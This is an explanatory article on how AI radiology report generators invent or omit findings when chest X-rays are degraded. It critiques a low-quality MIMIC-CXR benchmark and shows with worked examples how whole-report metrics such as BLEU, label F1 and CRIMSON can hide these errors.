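# Hallucinated findings in radiology reports generated from degraded images

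## How a report is generated and what a poor image takes away

A report generator is an AI model that writes a radiology report from one or more medical images. Most work on these models concerns the chest X-ray, the most common imaging examination in the world according to the review *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026). Training data for chest X-rays is also plentiful. MIMIC-CXR, the usual public collection, holds 377,110 images from a Boston hospital, along with the radiologists' reports on them.

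Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (2026) that developers have mostly built report generators as though every image were good. Hospital images are often noisy, blurred, badly exposed or cut off at the edge, and a degraded image carries less diagnostic information than a good image of the same patient would. Given a degraded image, a generator can report an abnormality the patient does not have, omit one the patient does have, or state, as radiologists routinely do, that the image is inconclusive.

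### What a report contains

A chest X-ray report has two main parts, which Kang, Lee and colleagues describe in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025). The findings record what the image shows in each part of the anatomy. The impression is a shorter interpretation that the referring doctor will act on. In one of their sample reports, the findings list a moderate pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) and a moderate pneumothorax (air in the same space) on the right, and neither on the left. The impression includes only the two abnormalities on the right.

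According to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a report should, where appropriate, identify factors that may compromise the examination's sensitivity and specificity, meaning its ability to detect disease that is present and to rule it out in patients who do not have it. If something prevents the radiologist from answering the referring doctor's question, the radiologist should say so and suggest further studies where they would help.

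### How the model produces the text

A typical generator has an image encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder is a neural network that divides the X-ray into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. The adapter converts these tokens into the format that the language model uses for words, so the model can process the X-ray and text in one sequence. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) describes a simple case, in which the encoder turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 visual tokens of 384 numbers each. The language model, GPT-2, represents each word fragment with 768 numbers, so the adapter is a single linear projection from 384 to 768.

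Larger systems use the same design. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes MAIRA-2, a public generator that writes the findings section. It turns each image into 1,369 visual tokens and passes them to a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its successor MAIRA-X, described in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), has a four-layer adapter and a 13-billion-parameter language model. It also receives the patient's previous image and report.

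The language model then writes the report one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the visual tokens, the prompt and the words already written:

p(next word | image, prompt, words so far)

The model writes the report one word at a time. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, it always chose the most probable word. Training adjusts the model to make the words in the radiologist's own report more probable on average.

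In that average, the word "no" in front of "pleural effusion" counts as one word among many, even though it reverses the medical meaning of the sentence. The model also takes the words it has already written as input, so after "there is a small right pleural", the word "effusion" is close to certain whatever the image shows. The language prior is what the model would write from its training text and the prompt, without evidence from the image. Because this prior can produce fluent text, a fluent report is weak evidence that the model made much use of the scan.

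### How chest X-rays go wrong

*Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues, lists the common faults in chest X-rays. Too little exposure leaves the lungs too pale, and too much leaves them too dark. The lung bases and the position of tubes are hard to judge if the image is underexposed or the patient took a shallow breath. *Retaking assessment system based on the inspiratory state of chest X-ray image* gives the example of emphysema, which appears as over-inflated lungs and which a reader may miss if the patient did not breathe in fully.

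Rotation, where the patient is slightly turned, distorts the outlines of the heart and the large vessels. Radiographers check for it by comparing the distances from the inner ends of the two collarbones to the midline of the spine. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) describes this test and one for cropping, which an image passes if it includes the tops of the lungs, the outer rib margins and the two lower corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Cropping out the top of a lung may remove the only sign of a pneumothorax. Motion blurs fine detail. A chin, an arm or a necklace can cover part of the chest, and some artifacts look like lesions.

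Many of these faults occur together in portable imaging, where a technologist brings the machine to a patient who cannot get out of bed. *Call to Action*, a quality study at a single institution, found 231 problematic images among 500 portable chest X-rays. About half of the 231 were missing some anatomy. Of the problematic images, 168 had a repeat study within a week, and comparing the two showed that the technical problem had impaired the detection of disease in 43.5% of those 168. *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings* covers 100 X-rays from spring 2020, nearly all taken with the patient sitting or lying. Only four were satisfactory in every technical respect. Eighty showed rotation, and in 41 a shallow breath had obscured the lower parts of the lungs.

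Sicker patients tend to get worse images, so the poor images are often the ones with the most to report. *PadChest-GR* (2024), which introduces a dataset of Spanish chest X-rays, attributes the lower quality of its bedridden and intensive-care cases to immobility and poor positioning. The same pattern appears in the part of MIMIC-CXR that Zhu and colleagues graded for quality, where support devices such as tubes, lines and pacemakers were present in 51% of the mildly poor images and 63% of the severely poor ones.

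### What a radiologist does with a poor image

The first remedy for a poor image is to take it again. A physician or technologist usually decides this on the spot, and the judgment varies between operators. *AAPM task group report 305*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, calls an image that never reaches the radiologist a reject. Dasegowda and colleagues give reject rates for chest X-rays of mostly 4% to 15%, although some audits judged more than 80% of images to be less than ideal. Many imperfect images therefore reach the radiologist. Dasegowda and colleagues suggest that the faults are often minor, or that a second attempt would be no better, as with a ventilated patient who cannot take a deep breath.

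The radiologist then writes the limitation into the report. In *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), the Canadian Association of Radiologists asks for either an opinion or an explanation of the limitations, with suggestions for other tests when necessary. The explanation can be brief. One real report in *Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Reinforced Agent for Medical Image Report Generation* (2018) includes the line "Exam limited by patient rotation." Another describes "apparent cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart, partly accentuated by low lung volumes. The radiologist discounted some of the enlargement because a shallow breath makes a heart look bigger than it is.

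Some reference reports leave out remarks on image quality. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) compares exhaustive reports with minimal versions of the same reports. One exhaustive version notes a portable image with low lung volumes and mild rotation, and describes the outline of the heart as normal "for this projection". The minimal version omits the note on quality and the qualifier, and describes the heart only as normal. A generator trained on minimal reports sees few examples of stating that an image is limited, and no other part of its training teaches it to do so.

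### Invented and omitted findings

An invented finding, or false positive, is an abnormality or device that the report states but the patient's image does not show. An omitted finding, or false negative, is an abnormality that is present but that the report denies or leaves out. These correspond to the error categories "false prediction of finding" and "omission of finding" in *RadRef* (2026), a paper on scoring reports. A whole-report score, which measures the agreement between a generated report and a reference as one number, can combine the two errors without distinguishing them.

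The more familiar word "hallucination" is less useful because authors disagree about what it covers. The 2026 review of chest X-ray report generation uses it only for reported findings that are absent from the image, and treats omissions separately. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) also counts missed findings as hallucinations. A figure for "hallucinations" may therefore include missed findings as well as invented ones, or only the invented ones.

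Omissions and lucky guesses are recurring borderline cases. A report can omit a finding by denying it ("no pleural effusion") or by not mentioning it. The denial is probably worse, because it can lead the doctor to think the finding has been ruled out. A lucky guess is a correct finding that the image doesn't support. For example, suppose a patient has an effusion that a degraded image doesn't show, and the model writes "effusion" because similar patients often have one. A study that compares the text with a radiologist's report from a good image will count this as correct, even though the model did not get the finding from the degraded image.

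### Errors with other causes

Some false statements in generated reports would appear even with a perfect image. The most common are comparisons with earlier scans that the model never received. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a report describes a pneumothorax as "new from prior exam" although the input contained no prior exam. Models learn to write these comparisons because they are common in the training reports. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which over 76% of MIMIC-CXR training reports referred to earlier exams. *MAIRA-2* (2024), the paper that introduced that generator, gives 40% for the full dataset, so the two counts must differ in method or in the reports they cover.

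The remedies confirm that image quality is not the cause. When Kang and colleagues gave three medical models earlier studies and other clinical context, false comparisons fell by 12.2% in findings and 18.0% in impressions. Li and colleagues left the image unchanged and altered the internal activations of the BiomedGPT model while it wrote impressions. Its score for unsupported historical language fell from 0.2373 to 0.1889.

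Made-up measurements are a separate problem. Heiman, Zhang and colleagues examined full reports from 11 generators in *FactCheXcker* (2024) and found that 78% of the measurements concerned the endotracheal tube, a breathing tube in the windpipe. The tube's tip should be 3 to 7 centimetres from the carina, where the windpipe divides. To measure this distance correctly, a model needs the positions of both points and the scale of the image. A generator can correctly report that a tube is present and still give a distance that nobody measured. If there is no tube, the error is an invented finding.

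The scan itself is a third source of error. An MRI machine records frequency data, and software computes the picture from it. To shorten the examination, the machine can record only a fraction of the data, and a neural network fills in the rest from patterns in its training scans. In *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2021), Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues had six radiologists inspect brain images made this way at four and eight times the normal speed. Some images contained false vessels. In others, the network had made an abnormality look like a normal fold of the brain, yet these images still scored high on a standard measure of similarity to the full scan. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), Buğday, Saeys and Peck deliberately produced false details by making changes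 to the raw data that were too small to see. The usual quality measures could not reliably identify the affected images.

A report generator that accurately described such an image would still be wrong about the patient, because the error arose before the generator received the image. Ordinary chest X-rays do not need this kind of reconstruction, but neural noise filters for X-ray units are already on sale, so the problem is not limited to MRI.

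### A worked example of the language prior

The following calculation is an idealisation. No generator carries it out explicitly, and the likelihood ratios are assumptions. Suppose that the model starts with a prior probability for each finding, takes in the evidence from the image, and writes whichever of "present" and "absent" is likelier. Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

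The odds are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the image's appearance if the finding is present divided by its probability if the finding is absent. A ratio of 10 is good evidence for the finding, 0.1 is equally good evidence against it, and 1 is no evidence either way. Losing information moves the ratio towards 1.

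The priors come from the severely poor images of Zhu and colleagues, where the labels show pleural effusion in 35% and support devices in 63%. The first patient has an effusion, for which the prior odds are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. A clear image with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 5.4, a probability of 84%, and the model reports the effusion. A poor image with a ratio of 1.5 raises them only to 0.81, a probability of 45%, and the model omits it. The table adds a second patient, who has no support device.

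| True state | Image | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion present | clear | 35% | 10 | 84% | correctly reported |
| Effusion present | poor | 35% | 1.5 | 45% | omitted |
| No support device | clear | 63% | 0.1 | 15% | correctly left out |
| No support device | poor | 63% | 0.8 | 58% | invented |

In both poor images, the remaining evidence still favors the correct answer but is too weak to outweigh the prior. The same loss of evidence therefore leads the model to omit an uncommon finding that is present and to report a common one that is absent.

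The break-even point is a likelihood ratio equal to the probability of absence divided by the probability of presence. For the effusion that is about 1.9. For pneumothorax, present in 5% of the same images, it is about 18, so even the clear image's ratio of 10 would leave the probability at 36% and the pneumothorax out of the report. With no evidence whatever, this model would give every patient a support device and deny every other finding on the list. (Real models sometimes go further and confidently describe an image that nobody supplied, an error known as a mirage.)

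The result depends on the prior. Among the mildly poor images, 51% show support devices, and the same ratio of 0.8 gives 46%, so the model does not invent the device. A real model's prior is also not fixed. A prompt that mentions intubation or an earlier sentence about a tube will raise the probability of a tube. The look of a bedside image may do the same, because bedside patients more often have tubes. Zhu and colleagues warn that models trained on images of mixed quality tend to rely on such cues instead of diagnostic evidence.

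The example also gives the model only two choices, whereas a radiologist could write that the image is too poor to tell. Its largest omission is that degradation can add misleading features as well as remove information. Noise, a fold of clothing or a shallow breath can make the encoder produce features that resemble disease, and the likelihood ratio then favors a disease the patient doesn't have. Cardiomegaly appears in 28% of the severely poor images. If low lung volumes made a normal heart look large enough to yield a ratio of 4, the probability of cardiomegaly would rise to 61%, and the model would falsely report it even though the prior favored a normal heart.

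## Reports on chest X-rays that were poor when taken

Zhu and colleagues (April 2026) searched MIMIC-CXR for X-rays that were poor when taken, rather than adding noise or blur to good ones. They had several models write a full report from each image and compared the results with the radiologists' reports. Their results table shows that the wording of the generated reports was further from the radiologists' wording on the poor images, but agreement on which diseases and devices were present did not measurably change. They describe a consistent decline in performance as image quality falls, which is broader than what the table shows.

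### Where the images come from

*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients. To build it, the researchers identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. They then gathered all the chest X-rays those patients had at the hospital in the same years, including ones from outside the emergency department.

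About 66% of the images come from examinations with one view from behind (posterior-anterior, or PA) and one from the side. Another 33.5% come from portable examinations, in which the beam enters from the front (anterior-posterior, or AP).

Johnson and colleagues removed a few images of other body parts and blacked out personal details, but otherwise left the images as they were. Some still have missing anatomy, bad positioning or objects lying over the chest. Some also have printed text, because the software removed names and dates but kept labels such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). A model that could read such a label could use it as evidence that the patient has tubes, whatever the rest of the image showed.

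### How the grading worked

MIMIC-CXR has no quality grades, so Zhu and colleagues needed a way to assign them automatically. They started with retakes, which are pairs of images of the same patient taken minutes apart, where the second is presumably better. MIMIC-CXR doesn't mark retakes, so they looked for consecutive images with the same projection taken within 30 minutes of each other.

They dropped pairs in which the patient had changed position or the images overlapped too little. They measured overlap as the area common to both images divided by the total area the two cover, with a cut-off of 0.7. A language model then screened out functional examinations, where a second image is planned, and radiologists checked the rest, leaving 100 pairs. The overlap rule probably excluded the worst cropping faults, because a first image that missed a third of the area in the retake would score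 only 0.67.

The grader itself combines several kinds of evidence. One is the exposure deviation index, a number stored with the image that compares the exposure the detector received with the target for that examination. By the standard definition:

deviation index = 10 × log₁₀(exposure index / target exposure index)

A value of 0 means the exposure was as intended, +3 means it was about twice that, and −3 means it was about half. Because the index comes from the detector, later adjustments to the image's brightness do not affect it.

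The grader also uses four image-quality scores, all from research on ordinary photographs. NIQE measures how far an image's statistics differ from those of natural scenes. MUSIQ is a neural network that handles images of varying resolution. CLIPIQA and TOPIQ assess whether the image's content and texture are preserved, and Zhu and colleagues describe both as relying on a model trained to match pictures with text.

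A vision-language model, Qwen-VL-30B, then receives the X-ray with these five numbers in its prompt. The prompt follows EUR 16260, a European standard for X-ray quality, and instructs the model to check anatomical landmarks and exposure. The model rates the image as standard, mildly suboptimal or severely suboptimal.

To validate the grader, Zhu and colleagues ran it on the 100 retake pairs, counting a pair as a pass if the first image was graded equal to or lower than the retake. It passed on 99%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ties count as passes. A grader that put every image on the same level would pass on 100% of the pairs, and one that chose among the three levels at random would pass on about 67%, since six of the nine possible combinations are ties or place the retake higher. The 99% would be convincing if the grader had given most pairs two different levels, but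 they do not report how many pairs were ties. The check also doesn't establish where "mild" should end and "severe" begin.

Another way to grade images is to use the radiologists' own remarks. *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model extract whatever a report mentions about posture, image quality or technical problems, and answer "None" if it mentions nothing. This method draws on the judgment of the radiologist who read the image, but it can miss poor images because the minimal reporting style in *Reporting Practice Matters* leaves such remarks out.

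### The test sets and the scores

Zhu and colleagues used the grader's two lower levels to form the mildly and severely suboptimal sets, with 515 and 514 test images. They formed the standard set by a different rule, using 1,780 frontal test images from stationary machines. An auxiliary set holds 669 more low-quality images from the official MIMIC-CXR test split. The team removed every patient in the mild and severe test sets from the training data. At test time, each model received a single frontal image, with no side view or earlier examination.

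The main model was R2GenGPT, a specialised report generator whose language model stays fixed during training. The team also tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model, without further training. They tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, before and after fine-tuning them to write these reports.

The paper reports nine scores, but three are enough to show the pattern. BLEU-4 measures how many runs of one to four words the generated report shares with the radiologist's. RadGraph compares the two reports' findings, anatomical sites, and the relations between them. Label F1 uses CheXbert, a program that marks which of 14 observations, such as edema or support devices, a report contains. It combines precision (the share of labels in the generated report that also appear in the radiologist's) and recall (the share of labels in the radiologist's report that also appear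 in the generated one). A perfect score on each of the three is 1.

| Model | Score | Standard | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT | BLEU-4 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| R2GenGPT | RadGraph | 0.279 | 0.255 | 0.269 |
| R2GenGPT | Label F1 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | BLEU-4 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | RadGraph | 0.271 | 0.257 | 0.250 |
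| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | Label F1 | 0.252 | 0.269 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | BLEU-4 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | RadGraph | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | Label F1 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.2 | BLEU-4 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | RadGraph | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.162 |
| GPT-5.2 | Label F1 | 0.185 | 0.197 | 0.177 |

### Is the decline consistent?

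For R2GenGPT, the model behind the claim of consistent decline, only METEOR of the nine scores falls both from standard to mildly poor images and from mildly to severely poor ones. METEOR, another measure of matching words, goes from 0.174 to 0.166 to 0.159. Five of the nine scores, including BLEU-4 and RadGraph, are better on severely poor images than on mildly poor ones. Label F1 is the same on severely poor images as on standard ones, and slightly higher on mildly poor ones.

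The other models behave similarly. Every model in the comparison has a lower RadGraph score on both poor sets than on the standard set. Label F1, however, is higher on severe images than on standard ones for both Qwen3-VL models, with or without fine-tuning. GPT-5.2 is the exception, with a drop of 0.008 in label F1. Its BLEU-4 is close to zero on every set, probably because it never learned the house style of the Boston reports, so that score doesn't measure the effect of image quality.

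Two more specialised generators, EKAGen and Mamba Xray, have results only for the standard and auxiliary sets. EKAGen's BLEU-4 falls from 0.120 to 0.103, while its label F1 rises from 0.294 to 0.299. Mamba Xray's BLEU-4 falls from 0.121 to 0.091, while its label F1 rises from 0.277 to 0.278.

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, and Zhu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Results for another generator, MAIRA-2, allow a rough estimate of the random error. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gives its 95% intervals on the official MIMIC-CXR test split as 37.8 to 39.1 for ROUGE-L, which measures words that appear in the same order, and 40.9 to 44.4 for label F1, both on a scale of 0 to 100. That split contains about 2,300 examinations with a findings section, according to *LaB-RAG*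 (2024). Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the smaller sets in the quality benchmark have wider intervals.

If R2GenGPT's scores vary from patient to patient about as much as MAIRA-2's, a difference between the standard set and either poor set would have to exceed about 1.6 points of ROUGE-L, or about 4 points of label F1, to be distinguishable from chance. R2GenGPT lost 2.8 points of ROUGE-L on mild images and 2.3 on severe ones, so the loss of text overlap is probably real, but the 0.5-point recovery between mild and severe images is well within the noise. Label F1 rose by 1.6 points on mild images and was back at its starting value on severe ones, though a real change of a few points in either direction could have gone undetected.

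R2GenGPT's scores also had little room to fall, since its recall on the standard images was only 0.254 and its precision 0.337. On average, it missed about three-quarters of the labels in the radiologists' reports, and about two-thirds of the labels it produced were absent from those reports. A model that extracts so little from a good image may be generating text largely from its language prior, in which case a worse image would not change the text much.

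### What the scores leave uncounted

The table gives no separate counts of invented or omitted findings, so precision and recall are the closest substitutes. R2GenGPT's precision was 0.337 on standard images, 0.353 on mild and 0.320 on severe, while its recall was 0.254, 0.288 and 0.274. These figures suggest that the model omitted slightly less on the poor images, with no clear trend in how much it invented. However, both measures are imperfect because one of the 14 labels is "No Finding". A report that wrongly calls the chest normal loses precision, just as one that invents a pneumothorax does.

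False positives can be counted separately, as Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* for several versions of their own generator on MIMIC-CXR. Adding a component that retrieves similar past reports raised label F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but also raised the false-positive rate from 8.6% to 10.8%. F1 on poor images could therefore stay level or rise even if the generator invented more findings.

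The reference reports also limit what the benchmark can detect, because the reference for a poor image is usually what a radiologist wrote after looking at that same image. Suppose a shallow breath hides a small effusion at the base of the lung. If the radiologist doesn't report it and the generator writes "no pleural effusion", every score counts this as agreement, even though the patient has an effusion. The benchmark can detect when a generator misses findings that a radiologist saw, but mostly not when both miss a finding because the image hid it.

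The scores also do not show whether a model ever reported that an image was too poor to read, because none of CheXbert's 14 labels concerns image quality. A generator would get no label F1 credit for writing "lung bases not assessable due to rotation", and would not be penalized for confidently describing those lung bases if its guess matched the reference.

### Other explanations for the lower scores

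Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to image quality for two reasons. Their models perform about as well as the best existing generators on good images, so a weak model is an unlikely cause, and they withheld side views and earlier examinations so that only image quality would vary. But the three sets also contain different patients, and those with the worst images were sicker. Compared with the mild group, the severe group had more support devices, a higher rate of lung opacity (39% against 34%) and fewer patients with no finding (11% against 14%). The paper gives no such figures for the standard set, but its patients probably differ more from the severe group, since people who can get to a stationary machine tend to be in better health.

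Sicker patients also have reports that are harder to match word for word. Fan and colleagues observe that existing generators overproduce stock phrases such as "no acute cardiopulmonary process". These phrases fit a healthy outpatient's report much better than an intensive-care patient's, so BLEU-4 could be lower for sicker patients even if every image were equally sharp. Label F1 may rise instead, because it tends to increase as the labelled findings become more common. Sharma and colleagues found more errors in reports on examinations with more lines and tubes, both in the radiologists' original reports and in those from MAIRA-X. Some of the difficulty comes from the patient's condition and would remain even with a technically perfect image.

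The radiologists also had more information than the models. Johnson and colleagues note that the hospital's radiologists could consult earlier scans and a short clinical history, and could adjust the contrast on screen. Because intensive-care patients often have an X-ray every day or so, their reports probably contain more comparisons with earlier scans, which would lower a single-image generator's text overlap on the poorer sets. The generator is also at a disadvantage on the standard set, because most examinations on stationary machines include a side view that the radiologist saw and the generator did not. It's hard to know which disadvantage is larger.

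Image quality is confounded with machine type because machine type defines the standard set. Comparing standard with severe images largely means comparing stationary machines with portable ones, which differ in projection, patient posture and the kind of patient who needs them. A good portable image would be the natural comparison for a poor one, but the scheme has no obvious place for it.

The grader may also add a bias. Zhu and colleagues take the larger share of support devices in the severe set as a sign that the grader works, because difficult bedside conditions produce poor images. But a grader that marked down any image with visible tubes would produce the same pattern. If the grader did this to any extent, results on the severe set partly measure how well models report on images with tubes.

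The paper does not specify which images the baseline R2GenGPT model was trained on, although it compares that baseline with a version trained by a new method meant to make generators robust to poor images. The training portions of the mild and severe sets hold about 48,000 images. If the baseline was trained on them, its stable label F1 might reflect that training. If it was trained only on standard images, the stability is more surprising.

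The auxiliary set has these problems too, because the official test split differs from the training data even before any grading. In *LaB-RAG*, AP views make up 64.1% of the test examinations and 49.9% of the training examinations. In the version of the split that Fan and colleagues used, the mean age was 67.7 years in the test set and 56.8 in the training set.

The 100 retake pairs would have allowed a better experiment. The two images in each pair show the same patient at most half an hour apart, so nearly everything except image quality is held constant. Zhu and colleagues show one pair as an illustration, in which the report from the retake was closer to the radiologist's than the report from the first image, but they don't publish scores for the full set. An estimate from only 100 pairs would be imprecise, but it would come much nearer to isolating the effect of image quality than a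 comparison of three different groups of patients.

### Other tests on bedside and unfamiliar images

Fan and colleagues also ran their generator on 22 examinations from a local cohort outside the public datasets. Label F1 was 0.071, against 0.483 on MIMIC-CXR, a far larger drop than any across the quality grades. Two physicians reviewed the generated reports and found unsupported statements about devices in 7 cases for the generator and 15 for a baseline model, and unsupported comparisons with earlier scans in 9 and 20. The quality benchmark has no such direct counts of invented content in full reports. But Fan and colleagues did not sort these results by image quality, so the drop could come from different equipment, patients or reporting habits. They also consider 22 examinations too few for stable comparisons between models.

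Other researchers have asked general-purpose models narrower questions about X-rays of patients with tubes and lines. Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, gave 4,813 chest X-rays to GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested whether the models could identify four types of device and judge their position. Theocharidou, Tsinaris and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, examined a similar task on X-rays from intensive care. Both studies concern the kind of patient whose images are most often poor. Neither design can show which devices a model would mention in a full report, where the prompt doesn't ask about a particular device.

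The evidence from chest X-rays is at best suggestive for CT and MRI. A low-dose CT scan is noisy in a different way from an underexposed X-ray, and the generator has to describe many slices instead of one or two views. Zhu and colleagues say their results still need checking on CT, MRI and images from other hospitals.

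## Why whole-report scores can hide invented and omitted findings

Some whole-report scores count shared words, others count shared diagnoses or medical terms, and the newest use a language model to list the errors. Any of these scores can stay the same while one kind of error becomes more common.

### A denied pneumothorax

Suppose a radiologist writes, "The heart size is normal. The mediastinal contours are normal. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion. There is a small right pneumothorax." A generator repeats the first four sentences but replaces the fifth with "There is no pneumothorax," so its report omits the only abnormality.

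BLEU-4 looks at runs of one, two, three and four words in the generated report and computes the share of each that also appears in the reference. Leaving out punctuation, the generated report has 23 words and the reference has 25. They share 22 of 23 single words, 20 of 22 pairs, 19 of 21 triples and 18 of 20 runs of four. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of these shares multiplied by a penalty for being shorter than the reference:

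BLEU-4 = e^(1 − 25/23) × (22/23 × 20/22 × 19/21 × 18/20)^(1/4) = 0.84

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both reports, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence has 22 words, which gives a precision of 22/23, a recall of 22/25 and a score of 0.92.

A second generator might write "Small right pneumothorax. No effusion. Lungs clear. Normal heart size and mediastinum." This report is correct, but its BLEU-4 is 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and its ROUGE-L is 0.16. The first generator's report, which wrongly rules out a pneumothorax, scores much higher on both metrics.

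Real reports give similar results. In *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (2024), Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal edited radiologists' reports from MIMIC-CXR and scored each edited version against its original. Deleting a sentence about a disease gave an average BLEU-4 of 0.74 and ROUGE-L of 0.85. Deleting a sentence unrelated to the image, such as a note about calling a nurse, gave the same averages. They also compared 207 normal reports with a standard normal report built from stock sentences. Each pair had the same medical content, but BLEU-4 averaged 0.15.

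### Scores based on medical content

Label F1 scores the pneumothorax example correctly. CheXbert would mark the reference as positive for pneumothorax and the first generated report as positive for "No Finding". No positive label matches, so that report's F1 is 0. The short, correct report gets 1.

The RadGraph score is the F1 of the overlap between the two reports' medical terms and relations. A hand count of the terms alone, treating "pneumothorax, present" and "pneumothorax, absent" as different, gives 13 in the reference and 11 in the first generated report. Ten match, so the F1 is 0.83. The terse report gets 0.78 because it leaves out several words and "mediastinum" does not match "mediastinal". Unlike this hand count, the RadGraph program also scores relations, and it might divide the terms differently. RaTEScore also compares medical terms, but it accepts synonyms, allows for negation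 and gives more weight to diagnostically important terms, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *RadEval*, a software collection of these scores. RaTEScore should therefore penalise the denial more than RadGraph does.

GREEN uses a language model to match findings between the two reports and count clinically significant errors in six categories. Its score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. If the model matches the four normal sentences and counts one error, the score is 4/5, or 0.80. With ten normal sentences, the score would be 10/11, or 0.91, even though the report would still omit the pneumothorax.

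Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, tried to solve this by leaving normal findings out. Their language model gives each abnormality a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change treatment without being urgent, 0.25 if it has little effect on care, and 0 if it is expected or benign. When the reference contains at least one weighted abnormality, the score starts from:

S = (credit for correct findings − weight of invented findings) / weight of findings in the reference

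Another formula keeps negative scores above −1. The report that incorrectly lists no pneumothorax gets no credit and contains no invented findings, so it scores 0, the same as a standard normal report would.

| Score | Denies the pneumothorax | Correct but terse |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.84 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph, terms only, counted by hand | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Label F1 | 0 | 1 |
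| GREEN | 0.80 | 1 |
| CRIMSON | 0 | 1 |

CRIMSON still combines the two kinds of error. If a generator correctly reported the pneumothorax but also invented a finding of equal weight, the credit and the penalty would cancel, and the score would again be 0. A reader who saw only the score could not tell this report from one that missed the pneumothorax and invented nothing.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) counts missed and unsupported findings separately. It uses a language model to split both reports into single findings and match them. The denied pneumothorax would count as one missed finding and no unsupported ones.

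### How sicker patients raise F1

Label F1 also depends on how many patients have the finding. In terms of correct positives (TP), invented findings (FP) and omitted findings (FN), it is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In a hypothetical test, a generator receives 1,000 good images, 200 of which show an effusion. It reports 30% of the effusions (its sensitivity) and invents one in 10% of the patients without an effusion (its false-positive rate). It then receives 1,000 poor images from sicker patients, 400 of whom have an effusion. Its sensitivity drops to 27% and its false-positive rate rises to 12%.

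| Images | Effusions | Correct | Omitted | Invented | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 200 | 60 | 140 | 80 | 0.353 |
| Poor, sicker patients | 400 | 108 | 292 | 72 | 0.372 |
| Poor, same patients as the good images | 200 | 54 | 146 | 96 | 0.309 |

Both error rates got worse, yet F1 rose from 0.353 to 0.372. There were twice as many effusions, so a positive statement was more likely to be right, and precision rose from 43% to 60%. The last row applies the worse error rates to the original patients, and F1 falls to 0.309.

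The raw number of invented effusions is also misleading. It fell from 80 to 72 because only 600 patients in the sicker group lacked an effusion, compared with 800 in the first group. Like F1, the number of invented findings per report should therefore be compared between groups with equal amounts of disease.

The doubling in this example is larger than the differences in real data. In the images that Zhu and colleagues graded, 11 of the 13 abnormality and device labels were more common in the severely poor group than in the mildly poor one. Pleural effusion rose from 29.1% to 34.7%. If sensitivity stayed at 30% and the false-positive rate at 10%, that rise alone would lift the F1 for effusion from 0.389 to 0.403. R2GenGPT's label F1 differed by at most 0.016 between quality levels, so a shift in prevalence of this size could hide a real decline, at least for one finding.

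### Averages, missing labels and uncertain references

Averaging over findings can hide a serious failure on a rare one. The severely poor images average about 2.6 positive labels each, and 2% of those positives are pneumothorax. Suppose a generator that used to catch every pneumothorax starts to miss them all. Recall drops by only 2 percentage points if the researchers pool all 14 labels before computing it, but by 7 points if they compute recall for each label and then average. The larger drop is easier to notice, but a modest improvement on a few other labels could still cancel it.

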